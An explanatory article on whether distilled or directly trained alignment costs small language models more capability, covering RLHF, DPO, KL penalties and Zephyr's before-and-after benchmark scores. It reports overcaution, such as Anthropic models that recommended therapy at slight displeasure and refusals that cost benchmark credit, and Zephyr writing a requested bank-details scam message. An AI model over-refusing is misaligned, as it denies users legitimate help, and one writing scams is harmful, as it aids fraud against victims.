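# Distilled and directly trained alignment in small language models: which costs less capability?

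## The two ways to align a small model, and how a capability cost is counted

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Alignment training, which takes far less computing, then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions in a way people like. It sometimes also leaves the model able to solve fewer maths problems or recall fewer facts than the base model could. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax or the capability cost.

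Developers can align a small model, here one with up to roughly ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), in two ways. In directly trained alignment, the small model writes its own responses, and people, or some stand-in for people, score them. In distilled alignment, a larger model, called the teacher, supplies the training signal for the small model, called the student. Zephyr, which the company Hugging Face released in 2023, and Google's Gemma 2 are the usual examples of distilled models. People often say that distilled models keep more of their reasoning and knowledge through alignment. This is hard to test because a teacher can add knowledge while the training removes other knowledge, and a test score measures only the net change.

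### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, even when the text is a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then moves on to executive orders and gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but alignment changed how the answer was presented, so a test that accepts only a clean answer will score Tülu higher for the same knowledge.

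Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and much of the tone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. In the standard pipeline, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and a person marks the better one. From many such marks a separate network, the reward model, learns to give any response a number. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. The language model then trains to write responses with high numbers, under a penalty for straying:

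$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a response. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over responses that $\pi_\theta$ itself samples. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

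$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ agree on every outcome $z$, and it grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the trained model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also limits how much the training can disturb the model's earlier skills. But the reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty does not restore skills that SFT has already weakened.

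Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the shortcut. The objective above has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this backwards expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. When one compares two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize on pairs of responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

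$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with most weight on the pairs the model currently orders wrongly.

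Both formulas are the same whether a person or a larger model did the judging, so DPO appears on both sides of this comparison. The two sides differ in the source of the signal. Alignment is direct when the small model samples the responses and the scores come from people, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a checker, such as a program that compares a final number with the right one. Pure cases have become rare. Lambert judges that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing as SFT data, so many "directly trained" models were probably first fine-tuned on a stronger model's text.

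### What a teacher can supply

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student is trained on the answers with SFT. Along with aligned behavior, the student learns the facts, worked solutions, habits of phrasing and mistakes in those answers.

A teacher can also rank two or more responses to a prompt. Researchers call these rankings AI feedback, and the student trains on them with RLHF or DPO. Much of the appeal is that AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs under a cent. The ranked responses often come from other strong models. In UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr's preference training, GPT-4 rated responses by four different models to each of 64,000 prompts. A student that runs DPO on pairs of these responses learns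 some of the better response's content as well as GPT-4's preferences.

Token probabilities are the most informative training data a teacher can supply. A written response contains only one token at each position, whereas the teacher's full distribution includes the probability it assigned to every token in the vocabulary. Training the student to match that distribution is called logit distillation. The teacher and student usually have to split text into the same tokens, and the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which favours developers who own their teacher.

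KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to use it to match a student's distribution $p$ to a teacher's distribution $q$. Forward KL, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]$, averages over the teacher's outputs and penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]$, averages over the student's outputs and penalizes the student for putting probability on outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

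Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three possible next tokens, and the student is too small to copy this exactly and can only learn one of two approximations. The narrow approximation assigns 0.96 to the first token and 0.02 to each of the others, while the broad one assigns a third to each. Forward KL is lower for the broad approximation (0.32, compared with 1.24 for the narrow one). Reverse KL is lower for the narrow approximation (0.58, compared with 0.68), even though it assigns only 0.02 to a token that the teacher gives 0.49.

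SFT on teacher-written text is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because the two have the same minimum when the teacher is fixed. The penalty in the RLHF formula is reverse KL, since it averages over the trained model's own samples. Forward KL naturally suits off-policy training, where the text comes from somewhere else, such as a teacher or a fixed dataset, and reverse KL suits on-policy training, where the student samples the text. On-policy distillation combines a teacher with student-written text by having the teacher score each token the student writes.

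### Subtracting one score from another

The ordinary definition of capability cost is a subtraction on one and the same test:

$$\text{capability cost}=s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{aligned}}$$

where $s$ is the score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax this way over a suite of general tests. So do Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, with the added demand that the tests share nothing with the alignment data.

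The result of this formula depends on which model is used as the starting point. Sun and colleagues write it with a pretrained model as the first term, but the models they train, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been aligned. Measuring from these models leaves out any capability lost in the earlier alignment. Sun and colleagues also list reasons for a drop that have little to do with forgetting, such as excessive refusals. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question gets no credit for it, even though it may know the chemistry.

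For distilled models there is a worse problem. The teacher's material can teach the student things, and the same training can make it forget things, so the observed change is a difference of two unknowns:

$$s_{\text{aligned}}-s_{\text{base}}=\text{gain from the teacher's material}-\text{loss from training}$$

In an invented example, two students start from the same base model, which scores 50. The directly trained student ends at 47 and the distilled one at 51, so direct training appears to have lost 3 points and distillation to have gained 1. But if the teacher's material alone was worth 5 points on this test, the distilled student should have reached 55. Its training therefore lost 4 points' worth of ability, more than the 3 the other student lost, assuming that student gained nothing from its own material. With the same final scores, the two losses would be equal if the teacher's material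 were worth 4 points, and distillation would have lost less if it were worth 2.

For someone who only wants a good small model, the distinction may not matter on a test that the teacher's material covers, because 51 is better than 47. It matters for everything else the model could do before, because those abilities may decline without an offsetting gain.

Comparing answers to individual questions before and after training gives a partial measure of lost capability. If a test has $N$ questions, and training turns $G$ wrong answers right and $L$ right answers wrong, the score changes by $100(G-L)/N$ points. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes that $L$ cannot be determined from the before and after scores alone. On a thousand questions, a rise from 50% to 51% could mean that the model gained ten correct answers and lost none, or that it gained 110 and lost 100, a fifth of those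 it used to get right.

Measured losses are not negligible. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models' answers to each multiple-choice question before and after training. They subtracted the changes between right and wrong answers that guessing alone would produce, because a model that guesses at random on two-option questions both times will seem to forget a quarter of them. Two of the models share a base, Llama 3.1 8B. They are Meta's own Instruct version and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by SFT on reasoning text from its large model R1. The figures are percentages of all questions in each group.

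| Question group | Instruct: lost | Instruct: gained | R1-Distill: lost | R1-Distill: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Maths | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |
| Culture (sport and film) | 25.3 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 |

The distilled model had a net gain of about 6 points, compared with less than 1 for the other model. Most of that difference comes from larger gains. The losses were similar, though the distilled model lost somewhat more on the culture questions. The two models also differ in data and purpose, and R1-Distill learned long-form reasoning more than it learned preferences, so this comparison can't settle how distilled alignment affects capability. It does show that a model's average score can stay nearly flat despite substantial gains and losses.

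Counting questions also has limits. In the invented example, $L$ can understate the loss, because a question counts as retained if training would have made the student lose the answer but the student relearned it from the teacher's text. Harmon and colleagues also warn that a model may still know a lost answer that the prompt no longer brings out, and that a gained answer often reflects better elicitation of old knowledge. When they gave code-specialised base models a chat-style prompt, forgetting looked large, partly because the models buried their answers in program code. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

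### What a fair comparison needs

Both students should start from the same base model, because base models respond very differently to alignment. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran the same procedure on several base models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Preference training with GPT-4 as judge improved most of them substantially, by more than ten points of win rate in some cases, but helped Llama 7B far less.

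The students should also reach the same degree of alignment, because a developer can make any method's capability cost nearly zero by hardly training the model or by setting $\beta$ very high. Alignment therefore has to be measured separately. Kim and colleagues measure it as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher probability, and they report the rise in this share alongside the capability cost.

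The two methods should be compared using similar data and computing, and even the choice of preference pairs can change how much capability a model loses. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs into four groups by a risk score, which is low when the starting model finds the two responses about equally likely, and trained on each group separately. Training on the lowest-risk group lowered general capability by 0.08 points and training on the highest-risk group lowered it by 0.84, while alignment improved by 3.33 in both cases. Both losses are small, but the second is about ten times the first, and only the choice of pairs differed.

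The strength of the teacher can distort a comparison in the same way. Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and separated three jobs a large model can do: writing responses, ranking them, and evaluating the finished student. When GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and GPT-4 ranked them, the preference stage seemed to add a lot. When GPT-4 also wrote the responses, plain SFT matched or beat the two-stage pipeline on every base model they tried. Much of the apparent gain from preference training had come from switching to a stronger teacher for the second stage.

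Finally, at least some of the tests should cover skills absent from the teacher's data. On those tests the gain term should be close to zero, so the subtraction again gives roughly the loss. The most obvious violation is a test question that also appears in the training data. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3 found questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, in UltraFeedback. A less obvious one is testing school arithmetic after training on teacher responses full of it, because the student has practiced the skill even if it has never seen the test questions.

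### The tests

Six benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, from law to abstract algebra | Answer key |
| GSM8K | School-level maths word problems that take several steps | Final number against the key |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, with no options to choose from | Match with accepted answers |
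| IFEval | Instructions a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format | Program |
| MT-Bench | A question and a follow-up, across eight areas including writing, maths and coding | GPT-4 gives 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 single requests, mostly for help or information | A model judge picks between the response and one from an older OpenAI model; the score is the win rate |

MMLU and TriviaQA mainly test knowledge, and GSM8K tests reasoning. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, which alignment is supposed to improve, so a base model's low score on it is weak evidence about lost ability. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, and their scores depend on tone, length and layout as well as content.

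None of these scores is exact. Lambert cites Olmo 3 project figures in which scores from repeated runs of the same reasoning models had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 0.88 on IFEval. The difference between losing 3 points and losing 4 is therefore reliable on MMLU but doubtful on IFEval. Changing the prompt can also move a score by more than this run-to-run variation.

If distilled models do keep higher scores, there are three possible explanations. Distillation may preserve ability, in which case a distilled student should still correctly answer more of the questions it got right before training than a directly trained model does, even in subjects the teacher's material didn't cover. It may add new ability that hides a loss, in which case scores should rise in the subjects the material covered and fall in others. Or it may mostly transfer the teacher's style, in which case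 the student should do well with model judges while its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA stay close to the base model's.

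## Before-and-after scores: directly trained small models and Zephyr

The most direct evidence on capability loss comes from developers who tested a model before and after aligning it. For directly trained models, the first such results came in 2022, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published RLHF results for several model sizes. Their results conflict on whether small models lose more capability than large ones.

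### RLHF across model sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven models at Anthropic, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The team trained reward models on these choices, ran RLHF, and compared the resulting models with the base models on MMLU, TriviaQA and five tests of common sense, science and text completion.

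With zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question, the average score fell after RLHF for the small models and rose for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With few-shot prompts, which also contain worked examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after. Python programming showed the same pattern by size, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. TriviaQA, the purest test of recall in the set, was the only test on which the large models did not improve. Bai and colleagues call the small models' losses severe, but they plotted the scores without a table, so readers can't calculate the exact losses.

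The experiment also put small models at a disadvantage that direct training doesn't have to involve. Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models were trained on few responses like a small model's. The small models were harder to train stably, and Bai and colleagues mention this mismatch as a possible reason for the difference by size.

A bigger complication for comparing the two kinds of alignment is that the small models went through logit distillation from a much larger model before RLHF. The team gave a 52B base model a long prompt of exemplary assistant conversations and stored its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. The best-known evidence that direct RLHF hurts small models therefore comes from models that had already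 been distilled, and the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

### InstructGPT's losses and the pretraining remedy

At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, aligned GPT-3 at three sizes: 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They called the results InstructGPT. Contractors supplied the demonstrations and the rankings, and the RLHF algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). These are the few-shot scores of the 6B models:

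| Test | Base GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| DROP (passages that need counting or arithmetic) | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| French-to-English translation | 35.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 67.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 69.4 |

RLHF lost 10 points on SQuADv2 and more than 5 on translation. SFT alone, on text that people wrote, lost 8.4 points on SQuADv2, so a model can lose this much without a teacher model or reinforcement learning. The RLHF run started from a more lightly trained SFT model than the one in the table, so the two losses can't be treated as successive stages of one run.

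The losses in OpenAI's models did not shrink with size. On SQuADv2, plain RLHF lost 10.8 points at 1.3B, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at 175B, and the largest model also lost most on the other three tests. The clearest conflict with Anthropic's results is on HellaSwag, which both teams used. Anthropic's large models improved on it after RLHF, while OpenAI's 175B model lost 3.2 points. The two teams' training differed in many ways. For example, Bai and colleagues point out that OpenAI did no harmlessness training. The finding that small models lose more capability therefore comes from one set of models and may not hold for others.

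Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep pretraining the model a little while aligning it. They added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\text{RLHF objective}\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text, and the added term rewards the model for still giving that text a high probability. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the term's weight, and a value of 27.8 worked at all three sizes. With this term, the 6B model scored above base GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and a little below it on DROP and translation. Labelers' preference for its responses did not fall. Adding the term roughly doubled the training time.

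As an alternative, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty at 1.3B, with base GPT-3 as the reference model so that the penalty pulled toward the model from before SFT. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and the reward dropped a lot. A likely reason the scores did not recover is that the penalty covers only the model's responses to the alignment prompts, so it does little to protect translation if those prompts rarely call for it.

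The recovery also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the 6B model with the remedy still scored 47.2 on SQuADv2, against 58.7 for base GPT-3, and 10.6 on DROP, against 20.0. Both tests count word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Worked examples show it the expected format. Some of the zero-shot loss is therefore probably due to how the model phrases its answers rather than to lost capability, though we can't tell how much from these scores.

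### Losses outside the usual benchmarks

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used about 222,000 human comparisons to align 6B and 32B versions of a commercial chatbot. After RLHF, the models more often produced invalid JSON, a structured format that other software reads. They also introduced themselves as "an AI assistant", whereas the SFT model had given its name, ChatGLM. Hou and colleagues call this capability forgetting. Neither failure would have shown up in MMLU or GSM8K scores.

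Their remedy resembles OpenAI's but uses different text. During RLHF they kept training the model to reproduce a small set of human-annotated responses to particular tasks. They don't report JSON error rates with and without this step, so it's unclear how much it helped.

Their scores start from the SFT model, so they leave out any capability lost during SFT. On AlignBench, a Chinese test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, PPO raised the 6B model's overall score from 4.58 to 4.90. Maths rose from 2.71 to 3.57, while logical reasoning fell from 4.02 to 3.90 and role play from 6.34 to 6.16. Human raters compared only the 32B models. They preferred the RLHF version far more often in creative writing (40% of cases against 8%), but in maths the split was nearly even (16% against 14%).

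The 6B reward model matched people's choices on only 59% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the 32B reward model reached 65%. A developer who uses only small models therefore trains against a rather noisy signal, which helps the case for using a teacher.

### More recent directly trained models

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adds a small trainable module that learns from a reward for helpful, honest and harmless responses, with a setting $\lambda$ that controls how strongly the alignment applies. When $\lambda$ was raised from 0 to 2, the Qwen2.5-7B version fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K and from 71.4 to 69.3 on MMLU. The Llama 3.1 8B version lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K and gained 0.2 on MMLU. The paper describes the fall in reasoning as slight, which fits the Llama version, but the Qwen version lost a fifth of its GSM8K score. Both models are about the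 same size and had the same kind of training, so most of the difference came from the base model.

The size of the loss can depend just as much on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a variant of DPO that also retains an SFT objective, a safeguard much like Zhipu's, in eight runs with different random seeds. Scores for extracting information from text fell by 0.55 points on average, too little to distinguish from no change. JSON output fell by 3.5 points and a routing task by 30.2, and routing was the worst affected in all eight runs. Losses were larger where a task's format fitted the preference data poorly, but this doesn't fully explain the results, because the preference data did not directly cover extraction either, and extraction scores showed no clear drop.

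Direct training has lowered scores by anywhere from 0 to 30 points, depending on the base model, the test and the safeguards, so there is no standard drop to compare with Zephyr's.

### How Hugging Face made Zephyr

Zephyr-7B starts from Mistral 7B, a base model from Mistral AI. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) aimed to align Mistral 7B without human annotation.

Zephyr's training began with UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first SFT run on the full collection produced a model that capitalized words oddly and often opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user had asked how to clean a car. The model had learned these quirks from GPT-3.5 Turbo along with its conversational style. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful responses and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

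The preference stage used GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. For each of the 64,000 prompts, the team used the top-scoring answer as the better response and picked one of the other three at random as the worse one. They reasoned that a random choice adds variety and makes the task harder than always using the lowest-scoring answer. They then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$, starting from the SFT model and using it as the reference. Zephyr never sampled its own responses during training. The released model had one pass of SFT and three of DPO, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

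On MT-Bench, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama-2-Chat 70B scored 6.86, although the latter, a Meta model, has ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Llama-2-Chat scored higher, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Tunstall and colleagues also report that Zephyr scored 61.44 on MMLU, the highest of the 7B chat models they compared. In the heading above this result, they say that their method improves academic performance.

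### Zephyr against its own base model

The Zephyr paper doesn't report the base model's scores, so it doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison. Tunstall and colleagues say that academic tests are useful for checking whether fine-tuning has damaged the base model's reasoning, but their table compares Zephyr only with other chat models. Most of the other 7B models in the table come from weaker base models, so Zephyr could beat them and still have lost ability during fine-tuning.

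The missing row is available from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking in which Hugging Face scored models with the same code and prompts. An early version had seven tests. The base model's results are on its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-v0.1*. Zephyr's are on its own card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, and in two proposed edits to that card, Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* and *Add evaluation results to model card metadata*.

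| Test | Mistral 7B | Zephyr | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 59.98 | 62.03 | +2.05 |
| HellaSwag | 83.31 | 84.36 | +1.05 |
| MMLU | 64.16 | 61.07 | −3.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.15 | 57.45 | +15.30 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 78.37 | 77.74 | −0.63 |
| GSM8K | 18.12 | 12.74 | −5.38 |
| DROP | 6.14 | 9.66 | +3.52 |
| Average | 50.32 | 52.15 | +1.83 |

Zephyr scored about 3 points lower than its base model, Mistral 7B, on MMLU and more than 5 points lower on GSM8K. Using the paper's own MMLU figure of 61.44, the MMLU drop is 2.7 points. The GSM8K drop is large relative to the base model's low score. Mistral 7B solved 239 of the 1,319 problems and Zephyr solved 168, or 30% fewer.

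The average rises only because of TruthfulQA; the mean of the other six tests falls by 0.4 points. TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure of retained ability, since alignment is supposed to improve truthfulness and the test had partly leaked into UltraFeedback. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Mistral-Instruct v0.1, Mistral AI's chat version of the same base model, also gained 14 points.

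The DROP scores deserve even less weight. Ouyang and colleagues' 6B GPT-3 scored 30, so the much stronger Mistral 7B probably scored 6 because the leaderboard marked many right answers wrong.

Base scores from another source give a very different estimate of the capability lost. *Mistral 7B* (2023), the paper that introduced the base model, lists 60.1 on MMLU and 52.2 on GSM8K. By those figures, Zephyr gained a point on MMLU and lost 39 on GSM8K. But Mistral AI sampled eight solutions to each maths problem and took the most common answer, while the leaderboard allowed one attempt. A table in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives the same base model 37.8 on GSM8K, a score from a later version of the leaderboard. The other five scores in that row match the earlier version exactly, so the difference must come from how the leaderboard ran or marked GSM8K.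 Zephyr's fall from 18.12 to 12.74 on GSM8K comes from a like-for-like comparison, but some of it may still be due to the way Zephyr laid out its answers.

Mistral-Instruct v0.1 starts from the same base model as Zephyr. By the leaderboard scores in the Zephyr paper, it lost 8.8 points on MMLU, 7.7 on HellaSwag and 5.5 on ARC, while Zephyr lost much less. This doesn't show that distillation preserves more capability than direct training, because Mistral-Instruct is not clearly a directly trained model. Tunstall and colleagues label it distilled SFT in one table and leave its method blank in another. In the Bielik table, Mistral AI's next version, Mistral-Instruct v0.2, scores 2.8 points below its own base model on MMLU and 5.3 above it on GSM8K. The MMLU losses of the two versions differ by 6 points, which is twice Zephyr's entire loss on that benchmark.

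### What each training stage contributed

Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four simpler ways to see which stages mattered. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one pass | 4.76 | 30.76 (1.63) |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 (1.23) |
| The same SFT, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 (1.44) |
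| The same SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 (1.22) |
| Released Zephyr: the same SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 (1.03) |

Most of Zephyr's improvement on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval came from SFT. Adding one pass of DPO raised MT-Bench by 0.36 points but AlpacaEval by only 0.42, about a third of the standard error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both. The evidence that DPO helps on AlpacaEval comes from the released model, which had two more passes of DPO and scored about 5 points higher than SFT alone.

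The further SFT on top-ranked answers lowered both scores, and the 7-point fall on AlpacaEval is well outside the noise. The paper's text reports only that this step had no impact. GPT-4's rankings evidently helped when the student learned from the contrast between two answers, but not when it was trained to imitate the top-ranked one. Perhaps the top-ranked answers, which came from a mixed pool of models, were worse examples than the GPT-3.5 dialogues.

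A low chat score can be misleading, as the DPO-only model shows. In the paper's sample, the model correctly answers a riddle about overtaking a runner, but because it had not learned when to stop, it goes on printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

None of the four simpler models has a published MMLU or GSM8K score, so the maths ability could have been lost in either stage. Tunstall and colleagues report that the model ranked its training pairs perfectly after one pass of DPO and that further passes did no harm. They checked for harm only on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which weakens their evidence that overfitting was harmless. Their example of improved maths also contains an error. Asked about a startup that halves its spending each year, the DPO model correctly calculates $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 but gives the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

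### Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat had different amounts of alignment

The comparison with Llama-2-Chat, which made Zephyr famous, is the closest the Zephyr paper comes to comparing distilled alignment with direct training. The two models differ in base model, size and what their developers were trying to achieve. GPT-4 judged the models on MT-Bench and had also ranked Zephyr's training data.

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr only for helpfulness and say that they left safety out. When they asked for a scam text message, both the SFT model and the DPO model wrote one. The DPO version offered a free iPhone in return for bank details and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Meta, by contrast, put heavy safety training into Llama-2-Chat, and *Exploring the Latest LLMs for Leaderboard Extraction* (2024) describes the Llama 2 models as improved in both helpfulness and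 safety. If Zephyr lost little capability, part of the reason would therefore be that its training left out safety.

Safety training can make a model less useful. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues had models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, so a model can overuse it. The conflict was also greater in smaller models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training their reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

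It is less clear how much making a model safer lowers its scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that all went through DPO, some of which had also been pretrained on extra text about AI behaving well. The models given the extra text were better aligned and scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests, though their MMLU scores barely changed. But in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged almost the same over five general tests after training on harmlessness pairs (71.45) as after the same method on helpfulness pairs (71.68). That model had already had safety training, so most of the capability loss may have happened earlier.

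An extra loss of 2 to 4 points would be about as large as Zephyr's entire loss on MMLU. So even if Llama-2-Chat lost twice as much as Zephyr, each measured against its own base model, the extra safety training could explain the whole difference, leaving no advantage for distillation.

Zephyr's before-and-after scores show that distilled alignment did not fully preserve its base model's ability. The measured loss on GSM8K is, if anything, an underestimate, because any maths Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5's dialogues would have raised its second score. Other losses would not appear in these scores. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier findings that alignment makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right, and that RLHF narrows the range of responses it gives. The scores also don't show whether direct training would have reduced Mistral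 7B's ability more. Testing that would require a second model from the same base, trained on human judgments of its own responses and just as willing as Zephyr to write the scam message.

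## Chat scores given by model judges

Zephyr is known mostly for beating Llama-2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench, which was judged by GPT-4, the model that had also ranked Zephyr's preference data. Tunstall and colleagues call the use of GPT-4 as evaluator the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 favours models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong. Later experiments suggest that the bias towards distilled models is large for students trained on text the judge wrote, and much smaller for a model trained the way Zephyr was.

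### How a response becomes a score

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades all 160 of a model's answers, and the model's score is the average grade.

AlpacaEval's score is a win rate against a fixed baseline model. In the first version the baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which good chat models of 2023 beat about 90% of the time. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, so its win rates are much lower.

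*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench and made the case for using a model as judge. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers to the benchmark's questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement was close to 100% when one of the models being compared was much better than the other and about 70% when they were nearly equal. Guessing would give 50%.

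The same paper shows that a chat score can depend little on knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Vicuna from Meta's LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base LLaMA-7B) | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| The full set, about 77 times as much text | 47.1 | 6.00 |

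Three thousand conversations produced nearly all of the MT-Bench gain. The rest of the data added 0.05 on MT-Bench and almost 10 points on MMLU.

### What raises a score besides a better answer

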